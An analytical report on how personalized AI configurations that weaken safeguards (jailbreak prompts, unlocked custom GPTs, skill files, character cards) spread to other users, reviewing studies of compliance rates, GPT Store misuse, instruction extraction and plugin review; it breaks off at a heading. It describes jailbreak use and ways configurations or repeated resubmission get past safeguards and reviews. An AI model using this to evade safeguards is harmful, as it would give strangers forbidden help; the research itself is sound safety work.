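# How unlocked AI personalizations spread from one user to others

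## What a personal configuration is and how it can be passed on

Companies build AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini around large language models, programs that have learned to write replies from huge amounts of text. The developer releases one model for everybody, and users then adapt it. They tell it to be brief, give it a name and a personality, upload their notes, or train a small add-on on their old writing. A *configuration* is everything a user adds to a model to change its behaviour: instructions, memory, files, settings or trained weights (the numbers inside a model that determine what it writes). The *base model* is the model as its developer released it.

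Developers also give their models *safeguards*, which are measures that keep a model from giving harmful help. Some come from training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests. A reply that declines a request is a *refusal*. Other safeguards are separate filters that check the model's inputs and outputs. A configuration can weaken safeguards, whether or not its maker meant it to. An *unlocked configuration* is one that makes a model do things its safeguards would otherwise prevent.

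People pass on configurations, including unlocked ones. Before stores for custom assistants existed, users traded jailbreak prompts (texts meant to get past a model's safeguards). In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 of these prompts from December 2022 to December 2023. The 803 user accounts that took part shared prompts mainly on Reddit and Discord at first, then mainly on prompt-collection websites from September 2023.

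Even if unlocked configurations circulate widely, they may not have begun as somebody's private personalization. Most of them could come from people who were writing for an audience from the start.

### What a user can change, and who holds it

The simplest layer is a saved instruction. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, a ChatGPT user writes this text once and it then applies to every chat. It can be up to 1,500 characters long on the cheaper plans and 5,000 on the others. OpenAI stores it with the user's account. The user's data export includes it, but people who open a shared link to a conversation do not see it. Because it is plain text, the user can also copy it and post it anywhere.

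Memory builds up with less effort from the user. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists its possible sources: past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, stored files, and connected apps such as Gmail. OpenAI holds all this, and the summary it shows the user can leave things out. Shared conversation links do not include the list of memories behind a reply.

Memory can still leave the account as text. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* gives users a prompt to paste into their old assistant, which asks it to list every stored memory, including any instructions on how to respond. The user then pastes the answer into Claude. As Willison (2026) noted, the import feature "is a prompt". *Make the switch* (Sanglaji, 2026) announced a similar tool for Google's Gemini, along with a way to upload a whole chat history as a ZIP file. Anthropic calls imports experimental and warns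 that Claude may drop personal details unrelated to work. These tools are for one person changing provider. The same text would load into a stranger's account too, but it is poorly suited to sharing because the assistant would then treat the stranger as having the first owner's job and family.

Uploaded files are a third layer. The user keeps the originals, and the company stores the copies that the assistant reads. Files are often shared as part of a *custom assistant*, a version of a hosted chatbot with saved instructions, files and tools. OpenAI calls its custom assistants "GPTs". Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Safer Chatbots* that neither users nor outside reviewers can see a GPT's instructions or files, so they can judge it only by its answers.

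A persona or character is also mostly text that gives a personality, a background and some opening lines. It may be stored on a character platform's servers or in a *character card*, a file that anyone can download.

A personal adapter encodes a user's history in trained weights. An *adapter* (usually a LoRA) is a small file of weights that changes a model's behaviour when loaded on top of it. Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) proposed one for every user in *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*. They trained a shared model on other people's data so that it knew the task. Then they froze it and trained a separate adapter, typically less than 1% of the model's size, on a single person's past behaviour. On a test of tagging movies the way a given user would, this raised accuracy from 47.8% to 60.0%. They tested on the 100 users with the longest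 histories, so the gain may be smaller for people with shorter ones.

Tan and colleagues wanted users to own these adapters, and a user who has the file can give it away. *PLUME* (2026) notes that storage is the practical obstacle for a company that would keep an adapter for every user. *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (2025) describes one response to this problem, PER-PCS, which assembles a new user's adapter from parts of other users' adapters.

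The last layer is a reward model, which scores possible answers by how much somebody would like them. Developers normally train one for all users, which averages out their different tastes. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives an example in which one person prefers formal replies and another prefers casual ones, so the shared model scores the two styles about equally and suits neither person. A personal reward model learns from one user's ratings. A developer uses it to train the assistant further or to pick the best of several answers the assistant has drafted.

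Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, showed how little such a model needs to store. They write user *u*'s score for an answer *y* to a prompt *x* as a weighted sum of scoring functions that all users share:

*r_u(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) + … + w_k r_k(x, y)*

Only the weights *w* belong to the user, and ten responses were enough to estimate them. These few numbers are easy to copy but useless without the shared functions, which the company holds. Human raters preferred the personalized answers to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) warns that a reward model trained only on one user's past feedback may amplify that user's more extreme preferences, and suggests pairing it with a shared safety model.

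The image generator Midjourney has for some time let users share something close to a personal configuration. Users rank pairs of images, and the company builds a taste profile from the rankings. A profile needs 40 ratings to start and about 200 to stabilize, according to Midjourney's *Profiles and Moodboards*. In Version 6, Midjourney kept the profile itself but gave each user a shortcode. Anyone who knew the shortcode could generate images with that user's taste, according to Midjourney's *Personalization*.

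### From one user's settings to a stranger's chat

In an invented example, a crime novelist is tired of an assistant that becomes vague whenever a scene turns violent. Over some weeks, the novelist writes standing instructions, corrects the replies and uploads a few chapters, until the assistant writes the scenes the way the novelist wants. This is the first step, steering, and so far it affects only the novelist.

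The second step is packaging, in which the novelist puts the instructions and chapters into a custom assistant, a character card, or a *skill*, which is a file of instructions that an assistant loads when a task calls for it. A custom assistant in ChatGPT, called a GPT, does not use saved memory, custom instructions or earlier conversations, according to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*, so anything the assistant had learned about the novelist is left out unless the novelist writes it in. The package is therefore a deliberately edited version of the personal configuration, and it may be milder or stronger than the original.

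Third, a *host* lists the shared configuration. The host is the company or site that stores the configuration and lets others find it. It adds a title, a description and perhaps a count of chats, and may check the submission first.

Fourth, a stranger runs the configuration. The stranger did none of the steering and may not be writing a novel. The permission to describe violence in detail, which was reasonable for the first user's purpose, now applies to whatever the stranger asks. The underlying model may also have changed, in which case the same instructions can have a different effect.

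How much anyone can do about the fourth step depends on how the configuration is shared. If the novelist shares a link, the host keeps the only working copy and can switch it off. GPTs, for example, run only inside ChatGPT. OpenAI moves them to a similar current model when it withdraws an old one, and it now plans to retire GPTs altogether. If the novelist shares a file, every download is a new copy. The host can take down its listing, but the downloaded copies still work, and the people who have them can upload them elsewhere under another name.

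In *hosted use*, the model runs on a company's servers, under that company's filters, and the company can see a pattern of abuse and close the account. In *local use*, it runs on the user's own machine, where the only safeguards are those trained into the model and any the user installs. A link nearly always leads to hosted use, but a file such as a character card can be loaded into either a commercial service or an open model at home. *Character Flaws*, a study of harmful chatbot characters by the network analysis company Graphika, found character cards that people could download and run locally, and noted that users can retrain open models with no oversight from the developer. The host has the least control over a file that people run locally, because it can neither recall the copy nor filter the output.

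### Measuring what a configuration adds

To find out whether a configuration unlocks anything, a tester needs a fixed set of requests that the model is supposed to refuse. The *compliance rate* is the share of them that the model carries out. The tester measures it twice, on the same model with the same requests:

*increase over the base model = compliance rate with the configuration − compliance rate without it*

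The numbers in this table are invented. Each configuration runs on a different base model, and the tester sends 200 disallowed requests each time.

| Invented configuration | Carried out without it | Carried out with it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 116 (58%) | 120 (60%) | 2 points |
| B | 8 (4%) | 60 (30%) | 26 points |
| C | 20 (10%) | 10 (5%) | −5 points |

B unlocks more than A, although a test of only the configured versions would rank A as the worst, at twice the rate of B. A's base model already carries out 58% of the requests, so a recipient of A gets almost nothing that a plain chat would not have given. The measure is limited when the base model already complies with most requests. If it complies 95% of the time, a configuration can add at most five points. A small increase in that case means that the configuration is not the cause of the trouble, but the chatbot may still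 be dangerous.

Rodriguez and colleagues ran this comparison on real GPTs. They put five direct requests to each of 782 GPTs and found that 58.7% gave at least one answer that broke OpenAI's usage policies. They then put 688 of those sets to plain GPT-4. In 348 cases both the GPT and the base model broke the rules, in 34 only the GPT did, and in 14 only the base model did. The violation rate was therefore 55.5% with the configuration and 52.6% without it, an increase of about three points, which is far smaller than the 58.7% figure suggests. The increase is probably real, because chance alone would split the 48 disagreements as unevenly as 34 to 14 less than one time in a hundred.

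These percentages count a GPT as breaking the rules if even one of its five answers did, so they don't measure how often individual answers broke a rule. If every answer had an independent 16% chance of breaking a rule, about 58% of GPTs would fail. The rules also covered romantic companionship and academic cheating, so an ordinary essay written for a student could count as a violation. A small average can also hide a few large effects. Several of the romantic GPTs took on personas and an emotional tone that the base model did not produce from the same requests.

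Other comparisons had mixed results. *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (2025) used jailbreak prompts instead of direct requests and found custom GPTs more vulnerable than the base models, though some of the weaknesses came from the base models. The two studies need not conflict, because a configuration may have little effect on responses to direct requests and still make a model easier to jailbreak. *Pluralistic Behavior Suite* (2025) found that every model broke a company's rules less often when testers added those rules to its instructions, a drop like that of configuration C. The test covered only business rules, so the result does not carry over to harmful requests in general, but it shows that customizing a model can make it stricter.

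The clearest evidence that private personalization can make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests comes from research on memory. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave assistants harmless memories of a user's routines, hobbies and work, and compared their answers to harmful requests with those of the same models without the memories. GPT-4o's compliance rate rose from 14.5% to between 24.5% and 29.3%, depending on the memory system. The paper reports relative increases of 15.8% to 243.7%, which sound larger than the changes in percentage points. The smallest relative increase was 3.7 points, for GPT-4o-mini (23.1% to 26.8%), and the largest was 21.9 points, for DeepSeek-V3.2 (9.0% to 30.9%).

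Their explanation is that the memories supply an innocent reason for the request. In one example, an assistant with memories of a user's hiking trips interpreted a dangerous question as one about campfires. In a further test on GPT-4o, compliance rose mainly when the memories matched the topic of the request. Nobody in these experiments was trying to unlock anything, so an increase in compliance over the base model shows a configuration's effect but is very little evidence of its maker's intent.

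### When personalization is the source

To show that an unlocked configuration in circulation came from personalization, researchers would need to find a single artifact that someone first made for private use and later shared, and that raises compliance for its recipients. The increase has to appear with the recipient's model and without the first user's memory, because packaging may have removed whatever raised compliance for the first user.

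Guo and colleagues studied private memories that raise compliance, but nobody passed these memories on, and ChatGPT's sharing features would not have included them. Rodriguez and colleagues studied publicly shared assistants and found a small increase in compliance, but they have no record of how each assistant began. Some of their findings suggest that certain assistants were made for the public from the start. A number of the romantic GPTs linked to outside services that advertised similar chatbots, which looks more like marketing than like a private companion that its owner decided to share. Graphika likewise found communities that make characters for others from the beginning, holding competitions for new ones, taking commissions and polling users for ideas.

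The best evidence would be the dates when a configuration was used and published. A host could check its logs to see whether only the maker used an assistant for weeks before publishing it, and whether the published version differs from the private one. There is less evidence for files, because a card or an adapter may have been on someone's disk for months before its first upload, and the host sees only the upload.

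## Public custom assistants in the GPT Store

OpenAI introduced GPTs in November 2023 and opened the GPT Store, a public catalogue of them, on January 10, 2024. Researchers could search the store, read its listings and chat with the GPTs, but could not see how a maker had used a GPT before publishing it.

### Building, sharing and checking a GPT

Building a GPT took no programming. The builder wrote instructions in ordinary language, could upload up to 20 files for the GPT to consult, and switched on tools such as web browsing or image generation. Builders with more technical skill could also connect the GPT to an outside service, which it would call during a chat. None of this changed the underlying model. The builder also added a name, a description and some conversation starters, which were ready-made questions that visitors could click.

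The builder then chose who could use the GPT. In the July 2026 version of OpenAI's *Sharing and publishing GPTs*, the narrowest setting was invite-only, which on a personal account meant only the builder. A wider setting allowed anyone with the link to use the GPT, and the widest listed it in the store, where strangers could find it by searching. Business and school workspaces also let builders share with up to 100 named people or groups, or with the whole workspace.

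A separate setting could let colleagues view a GPT's settings and duplicate it, or edit it. People who came through a public link or the store could only chat with it. The GPT's instructions were hidden from them but poorly protected. *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* tested 14,904 GPTs and extracted the instructions from more than nine in ten. Anyone who gets the instructions this way can build a duplicate under another account, and removing the original does not affect the duplicate.

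Before a GPT went public, OpenAI could ask for a builder profile with a name or a verified website, and could check the GPT automatically against its rules. Rodriguez and colleagues describe a review that combined automated and human checks. A builder whose GPT failed could change it and try again, or appeal if OpenAI offered that option. During an appeal, the builder could still use the GPT privately but could not edit or share it. The builder could also keep the GPT private instead of publishing it, so a failed check prevented sharing but not personal use.

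Most people can no longer publish GPTs. According to the November 2026 version of OpenAI's *Sharing and publishing GPTs*, personal accounts cannot create or publish them. Existing GPTs still work, but OpenAI plans to retire them.

### How many GPTs advertised a forbidden use

*GPTRACKER*, by Shen, Shen and colleagues, the same group behind *Do Anything Now*, describes the largest search for rule-breaking GPTs. Because the store's front page displayed only about 200 GPTs, the group searched the store for each of the 10,000 most common English words every two weeks in 2024. Their collection grew from 511,479 GPTs on March 26 to 755,297 on October 23, after 16 rounds.

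Most GPTs were probably never listed in the store. Users had created more than three million within two months of the launch of GPTs, about six times as many as the first search found. The search surely missed some GPTs that were in the store under words the researchers didn't try, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that many builders kept their GPTs private or shared them only by link.

To find misuse, the researchers gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, each GPT's name, description and conversation starters. The model scored the listing from 0 to 1 for the risk that it broke each of 11 groups of rules drawn from OpenAI's policies, such as those on fraud, malware and hate speech. The researchers ran every query three times and averaged the scores. They chose a cut-off of 0.70 because it worked best on 459 GPTs they labelled by hand. This left 3,166 candidates. Two of the researchers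 then read each listing and counted a GPT as misused only if both thought it broke the rules. They agreed about 86% of the time and counted 2,051 GPTs as misused.

That is about 0.27% of the collection. The largest groups were illegal activity (710 GPTs), fraud (544) and economic harm (338), and some GPTs fell into more than one group. Many of these GPTs are not unlocked configurations in the sense used here. The economic harm group included a lot of sports betting advice, and the fraud group included many tools for rewriting AI-written text to evade detectors. OpenAI's rules barred GPTs for these purposes, but a chatbot without any customization might well have helped with both tasks.

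The misused GPTs averaged 361 conversations each, or about 740,000 in total. One GPT that disguises AI-written text had 300,000 of these, about 41%. Without it, the average drops to about 215. This GPT must belong to the fraud group, because no other group had enough total use to contain it. The 544 GPTs in that group averaged 578 conversations, or about 314,000 in total, so the other 543 had roughly 14,000 between them, about 27 each. A builder could reach 27 by testing a GPT and showing it to a few friends. These figures are rough because the store rounds its counts, but they show that a public listing is weak evidence that a configuration circulated. For comparison, the GPTs in the *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis*, a random sample from an earlier crawl, averaged about 1,200 conversations by February 2025.

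The 2,051 misused GPTs came from 1,634 builders, 1,509 of whom (92.35%) made only one. This is consistent with individuals publishing tools they had first made for themselves, but also with people trying out a new feature. The count excludes ordinary GPTs, so a builder with one misused GPT may also have published dozens of harmless ones.

The remaining 125 builders made 542 misused GPTs, over a quarter of the total, and some of them were clearly building for other people. One published 97 in four hours on the day after the store opened, all for getting text past AI detectors. Shen and colleagues recorded when each GPT was created and which search rounds it appeared in, but they do not report the time between its creation and its first appearance. For GPTs created after the first round, that would show roughly how long the builder had kept the GPT private.

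The researchers checked whether the GPTs delivered what they advertised by clicking the builders' conversation starters in 1,314 of them. In about three-quarters of the 4,579 conversations, the GPT used no tools and relied on its instructions alone. These GPTs answered 84% of the starters about malware, 77% of those about illegal activity and 46% of those in the hate speech group. GPTs that called an outside service without also using built-in tools answered every starter about illegal activity, about 23 percentage points more than those without tools. That result is based on very few cases, since there were only 22 such GPTs across all groups. In the economic harm group, they answered less often than GPTs without tools, mostly because the connection failed.

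The researchers did not test all these starters on a plain model, so the increase over the base model is unknown. In their one direct comparison, GPT-4o refused a question about crossing a border illegally, and a GPT answered it. When they extracted this GPT's instructions, they found a well-known jailbreak prompt, so in this case at least, the builder had taken the unlocking part from a text that was already public.

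### What a count of listings misses

A builder who wants a GPT to stay up has a reason to describe it blandly, and a search of listings alone will miss it. Shen and colleagues found some hidden cases by running the web addresses in GPT listings through a service that combines the verdicts of many security companies. They identified 446 GPTs that led to 50 malicious sites, mostly phishing or malware. One builder had 80 of these GPTs, with names suggesting coding help, logo design and AI news. These GPTs expose users to attacks, which is a different problem from unlocking a model, but they passed OpenAI's review and the listing search would have missed them too.

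The method also missed some GPTs that were fairly open about their purpose. In the hand-labelled test, which included only GPTs that had already scored at least 0.5, the 0.70 cut-off caught 83% of the misused GPTs. Requiring both reviewers to agree removed more. They disagreed, for example, about GPTs named after real or fictional criminals, which might have been entertainment.

As a check, the researchers read 120 random listings that the model had passed and found no misuse. This suggests that the typical GPT is harmless, but the total number of misused GPTs could still be large. Finding none in 120 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.5%, which in a store of this size would be more than 18,000 GPTs. The researchers call their count a conservative lower bound, which is correct for GPTs that break OpenAI's rules but not for unlocked configurations, because some of the 2,051 refused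 their own conversation starters and others covered topics that a plain model would have discussed anyway.

The choice of rules affects the results even more than the method does. *Do No Harm?* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood, 2026) also used a model to score public listings. The researchers collected 6,233 medical GPTs in January 2026, scored 1,500 of them with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and flagged 49.8% using a cut-off of 0.45. Their rules covered health consultations, which Shen and colleagues had left out because OpenAI's guidance on them had become unclear. The sample deliberately included the 1,000 most used medical GPTs, which had the highest rate, 54.3%, compared with 33.6% for the 250 least used. Human reviewers checked a fifth of the sample and agreed with the model about 90% of the time, so model error alone does not explain the high overall rate, which reflects how many medical GPTs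 offer something close to a consultation.

Their data also show that some of the store's content was far from being anyone's personal assistant. One account had published 690 of the 6,233 medical GPTs, and the 20 most productive accounts had published about a quarter of the total.

### Removal and re-creation

On September 11, 2024, Shen and colleagues reported the 1,804 misused GPTs they had found by then to OpenAI. By their next search on September 25, 1,316 of them (73%) were gone, and more disappeared over the following rounds. GPTs also disappear for ordinary reasons, such as a builder making one private, but much more slowly. In the *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis*, 11% of a random sample of 16,717 GPTs were no longer available about eleven months after the original crawl. OpenAI almost certainly acted on the report, since the September removals were the largest in Shen and colleagues'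 study.

OpenAI responded quickly, but it had not found these GPTs itself, even though their public descriptions broke its rules and many had been online for months.

Five of 1,634 builders made a new misused GPT after losing an earlier one. One of them had advertised a GPT as jailbroken in its title. It disappeared around the end of July 2024, and on August 3 the builder published another under the same name without that word. The count of five may be too low, because the researchers could only match GPTs published from the same account and would have missed any builder who opened a new one. The last search also came only four weeks after the large September removal, which left little time to see whether those builders would return.

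Rodriguez and colleagues had much less success with their own report. They emailed OpenAI evidence of the violations they had found, including example conversations. OpenAI replied after five days, expressed interest, and asked them to submit each GPT separately through a public form, which they considered unfeasible for so many. Two weeks later, seven of the reported GPTs were gone, including ones for academic cheating, simulating a romantic partner and criminal hacking.

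It is unclear why the two reports had such different results. Shen and colleagues reported GPTs whose listings broke the rules, so a reviewer could confirm each case in seconds. Most of the evidence from Rodriguez and colleagues was the GPTs' answers, and for many of these GPTs the plain model gave similar answers.

### What GPTs did when researchers asked

In *Towards Safer Chatbots*, Rodriguez and colleagues avoid the problem of bland descriptions by testing how GPTs behave. They searched the store with keywords for three kinds of GPT: romantic ("girlfriend"), cybersecurity ("hacking") and academic ("homework"). They found 821 GPTs and could test 782. GPT-4o wrote the five direct requests to fit each GPT's title and description, then judged the answers. Its judgements matched a person's labels on 39 of 40 answers.

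The researchers had also planned to include indirect requests, such as ones framed as fiction. But when three of them independently labelled a sample of the answers, their agreement on the indirect requests was close to chance, so the team dropped those requests. Dropping them makes the results more reliable, but it also means the study did not test longer or more devious conversations, where a GPT's instructions might matter more.

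The overall violation rate of 58.7% combines rates of 98.0% for romantic GPTs, about two-thirds for academic ones and 7.4% for cybersecurity ones. It therefore depends on how many GPTs of each kind the keywords brought in, and doesn't represent the store as a whole. An AI-written entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Over Half of Custom ChatGPT Assistants Violate OpenAI Policies, Study Finds*, wrongly generalizes the figure in its title.

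The group with the highest rate is also the least dangerous. OpenAI did not allow GPTs dedicated to romantic companionship, so a romantic GPT breaks the rule by doing what its title describes, and there is little reason to expect a plain model to refuse romantic role-play. The cybersecurity group, where a violation could mean help with spying on somebody, had the lowest rate. Most of its violations came from requests whose purpose was unclear. One GPT refused to help with a monitoring tool when told that the target had not consented, but helped when consent wasn't mentioned.

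The comparison of 688 of these GPTs with plain GPT-4 showed an increase of about three points over the base model. The researchers also compared custom GPTs with GPT-4o.

| Who broke a rule at least once in five requests | Compared with GPT-4 | Compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Both the GPT and the plain model | 348 | 348 |
| Neither | 292 | 290 |
| Only the GPT | 34 | 34 |
| Only the plain model | 14 | 16 |
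| Increase over the base model | 2.9 points | 2.6 points |

The two comparisons agree closely, but both omit 94 GPTs, which is more of a concern. The researchers attribute the gap to platform errors, but the missing GPTs were not typical, since 77 of them, or 82%, were violators (the 459 in the whole study minus the 382 in the table). The increase would be 12.4 points if plain GPT-4 had followed the rules in all 94 cases and 0.4 points if it had broken them in all 94. Neither extreme is likely, but the estimate of three points is less certain than it looks.

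Rodriguez and colleagues conclude from this comparison that most violations come from the base model, and that customization tends to amplify its weaknesses rather than create new ones. The figures support the first conclusion well. Given the same requests, plain GPT-4 also broke a rule in 348 of the 382 cases (91%) where a GPT did.

The results give much less support to the claim about amplification. One bad answer in five was enough to count as a violation, so the comparison could not detect even strong amplification in the 348 cases where both the GPT and plain GPT-4 broke a rule. In the 34 cases where only the GPT broke a rule, none of plain GPT-4's five answers did, so on the paper's own measure these look more like new violations than amplified ones. The best evidence for amplification is the emotional tone of the romantic GPTs, which the researchers do not quantify.

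By this measure, a GPT's configuration could unlock something only in the 326 cases where plain GPT-4 kept to the rules. The GPT broke a rule in 34 of them, about one in ten. It kept to the rules in 14 of the 362 cases where GPT-4 had broken them, about one in 26. Some of the changes in both directions are probably noise, because a model can answer the same request differently on another try. So GPTs from these three groups usually did not give strangers forbidden material that plain ChatGPT would have withheld, but a minority probably did.

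GPTs that followed the rules had very slightly more chats than those that broke them, but the difference was too small to matter in practice.

### GPTs that are easy to attack

The *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis* reports a far more alarming figure, that over 95% of 14,904 GPTs lacked adequate protection. This figure measures security, since the researchers attacked each GPT with seven kinds of adversarial prompt and recorded whether the prompts worked. A cooking assistant that writes a scam email in response to such a prompt counts as vulnerable, although its builder never intended it to and an ordinary user would never see it do so. The paper is confusing on this point because it uses "exploitable" and "malicious" interchangeably, on the grounds that people can misuse both kinds of GPT.

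Anyone who opens an unlocked GPT can get responses that a plain chatbot would refuse, without supplying a jailbreak. If a GPT is only vulnerable to jailbreaks, the user has to supply one, and could often have used it on a plain chatbot instead.

Even so, the study bears on whether customizing a model weakens its safeguards. The researchers tried the same prompts on eight plain OpenAI models. Three of the seven attacks worked on GPT-4, and one or two worked on each of the others. None of the eight wrote the phishing email, but 91% of the GPTs did. Taken at face value, that is a much bigger effect than the three-point difference in *Towards Safer Chatbots*.

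The comparison is poorly matched, however. When the researchers asked the most and least vulnerable GPTs which model they ran on, most of those that answered named GPT-4 Turbo, which was not among the eight plain models tested. Most of those eight came out later than the GPTs, so some of the gap could come from newer models being harder to attack. The result for each plain model is also a single yes or no per attack, while the GPT figures are averages over thousands of assistants. A fair test would compare the same model with and without each GPT's instructions, as in *Towards Safer Chatbots*, but with jailbreak prompts.

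All of these results on unlocking describe older models. Shen and colleagues tested GPTs in 2024, and although Rodriguez and colleagues published their study in *Array* in July 2026, it compares GPTs with GPT-4 and GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* gives April 3, 2026 as the last day any custom GPT could use GPT-4o. Rodriguez and colleagues paid $10.06 in model fees to write the requests and judge the answers for all 782 GPTs, so repeating the tests on current models would be cheap, at least in computing costs.

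## Skills, plugins and persona files

OpenAI plans to switch off custom GPTs on December 11, 2026 and replace them with *plugins*, packages of instructions, reference files and connections to outside services. Google is replacing Gems, its custom assistants, with skills. Users open a GPT or Gem to chat with it, but they install a plugin or skill in their own assistant. This difference affects what a stranger receives when someone shares a configuration, and who checks it first.

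### The end of custom GPTs and Gems

The December date applies to all ChatGPT plans, but some US government customers and companies with a deferral from OpenAI have more time. In November, OpenAI gave their deadline as February 11, 2027. Comms With AI's *Custom GPTs and Gems to Skills*, a guide last checked against the companies' pages on December 4, gives February 28. Januschewsky (2026), *Custom GPTs werden abgeschaltet*, which worked through OpenAI's FAQ a few days later, also gives February 28. OpenAI probably moved the date, and it tells customers to follow the notice in their own account.

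Personal accounts had already lost the ability to make GPTs when affected Enterprise workspaces, the shared areas that large companies rent, lost it on October 26. According to OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ*, a public GPT retires on the timetable of the workspace where it was built, so people outside those companies are affected too.

Google's dates for replacing Gems with skills also depend on the type of account. It began rolling out skills to business customers on October 5 and in the Gemini app on October 13, according to *Google maps out transition plan to replace Gemini Gems with Skills* (McNeal, 2026). Gems on personal accounts became read-only on November 17 and disappear on December 17, according to *Google adds file attachments and sharing to Gemini Skills* (Siddiqui, 2026). Business customers keep their Gems until at least March 1, 2027, and schools until at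 least June 1.

OpenAI says it is making the change because plugins combine instructions, files and connected apps. Its help pages on GPTs do not link the retirement to misuse. Even so, the retirement will take every remaining public GPT offline, including the rule-breaking ones that Shen and colleagues found and any they missed.

Januschewsky and Siddiqui list what survives the move:

| Part of the configuration | GPT to plugin | Gem to skill |
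|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Become a skill inside the plugin | Carry over |
| Files | Become the plugin's reference files | Supported file types carry over, up to 100 MB in total |
| Tools | Connected apps carry over, but connections the builder set up by hand do not | Some built-in tools, such as Deep Research, do not work in skills yet |
| Sharing | Does not carry over; the plugin starts private | Permissions carry over |
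| Who starts the move | The owner | Google, which converts each Gem into a draft skill |

A GPT therefore loses its audience even if its owner migrates it. Only the last published version moves, and people who used the GPT get no automatic access to the plugin. Builders noticed this quickly, and a thread on OpenAI's developer forum about access after the migration had 44 replies by October 16. Many of the rule-breaking GPTs had hardly any users, and their builders probably won't go through a new submission for them.

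The retirement may also lead more people to keep their own copies. Comms With AI and Januschewsky both advise owners to copy their instructions and files before the deadline. That is sensible for a business, but it means text that used to run only inside ChatGPT will be on people's own disks, ready to load into another assistant.

### What a skill file contains

A skill is a folder built around a text file called SKILL.md. The file starts with a short header giving the skill's name and description, followed by instructions in ordinary language. The folder can also hold examples, reference documents and code. The crime novelist from the earlier example might name a skill "fight-scenes", describe it as "Use when revising violent scenes in my novel", put the standing instructions below the header, and add two chapters as reference files.

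Once a user installs a skill, the assistant can load it without being asked. OpenAI's *Skills in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT may use one or more skills whenever they seem helpful. *The Skill Shift* (Keene, 2026), a post about what the end of Gems means for teachers, describes a Gem as "a place you go" and a skill as something the assistant can use.

A skill's effect is harder to measure than a GPT's. GPTs ignore the visitor's own memory and instructions, so every visitor gets the same configuration. A skill loads into the recipient's ordinary chat, where the recipient's own instructions apply and other skills may be active. A tester who measures the skill alone could miss an increase in compliance that appears only in combination with something else. Unlike a GPT's visitors, the recipient can open the file and read it.

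The same skill file can work in assistants from several companies. Google and Microsoft both build their skills on the SKILL.md format, according to Comms With AI, and OpenAI uses it inside plugins. Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude now accept skill files, so the owner of a retired GPT can move its instructions to any of several assistants. Whole plugins are also becoming portable. OpenAI accepts a general format called Agent Plugins, which combines a folder of skills with a file describing the plugin. OpenAI's *Submit plugins* also links to a guide on adapting plugins made for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, before submitting them.

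Because skills are portable, the maker of an unlocking skill that one company removes can offer the same text to users of another company's assistant. But the text's effect depends on the model. Instructions that loosen one model's restrictions may do nothing to a model with different training, or may be blocked by a filter that the first service didn't have. Code may not work everywhere either. Januschewsky notes that ordinary ChatGPT chats can read a plugin's reference files but do not currently run its scripts.

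Keene's post also documents a small case of someone sharing a personal configuration. Keene built a skill that formats PowerPoint slides to a set of brand guidelines, tested it, and sent the file to a colleague. No host listed or checked it. The skill was harmless, so the case is not evidence about unlocked configurations, but it shows how little effort it takes to share a skill made for one's own work.

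### How a plugin gets into OpenAI's public directory

Reaching strangers through OpenAI's own catalogue takes far more work. According to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, every publisher must first pass verification as an individual or a business, and the directory displays the verified name. GPT builders only sometimes had to verify a name or website.

The publisher then uploads the plugin as a ZIP file, and automated checks examine its description and skills. If a check finds a problem with a skill, the publisher sees which skill it is and what needs to change, corrects the instructions or files, and uploads the package again. The required skill scans must finish successfully before the publisher can submit the plugin, but some other findings can be left for the review team to consider. The detailed feedback helps honest publishers fix mistakes, but it also lets a dishonest publisher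 keep revising a skill until it passes.

Next, the publisher confirms that the plugin follows OpenAI's policies and submits it to the review team. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* apply to every plugin in the directory, including those that contain only skills. If the team rejects a plugin, it emails the reasons, and the publisher can appeal by replying. After approval, the publisher chooses when the plugin goes public.

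Reviewers get more material for some types of plugin than for others. Some plugins connect to an outside service through a server that uses MCP (Model Context Protocol), a common standard for linking assistants to other software. Their publishers must supply five test cases in which the plugin should work, three in which it should not carry out the request, and a video of it in use. Publishers of plugins that contain only skills don't have to supply any of these.

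Skills-only plugins are the closest replacement for simple GPTs, the type of configuration that filled the GPT Store, and they come with the least test material. Reviewers can read all of a plugin's text, which partly makes up for this. But in Guo and colleagues' experiments, harmless memories raised compliance, and a reviewer would have found nothing in them to object to, so someone has to run a skill to detect a similar effect.

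OpenAI also checks changes to published plugins. To alter a skill in one, the publisher uploads a complete new package, which goes through its own checks and review before it can replace the old one. This keeps somebody from publishing a mild version and later swapping in a stronger one without a new review. For comparison, the builder of a published GPT could edit a draft and press "Update" to change the live version.

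Changes to the tools on an MCP server can go live faster, without a new package. OpenAI scans the server every day, and eligible changes take effect once they pass automated checks. New tools stay unavailable until they are approved. Publishers cannot currently add a server to an existing skills-only plugin, so they cannot get a plain text plugin approved without test cases and then connect it to an outside service.

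Some plugins carry an "OpenAI Verified" badge. According to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*, the company works with selected developers to review these plugins for quality, reliability and usefulness, but it warns organizations that the badge does not replace their own security review.

The new plugin catalogue should be much easier to study than the GPT Store, where Shen and colleagues had to assemble their own list. Eligible workspace administrators can now export the public catalogue as a spreadsheet, which can include developers, versions, skill details and the date each plugin was added. A researcher with an eligible administrator account could track which plugins appear and disappear over time, although the spreadsheet would not show how often anyone used them.

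### Sharing outside the public directory

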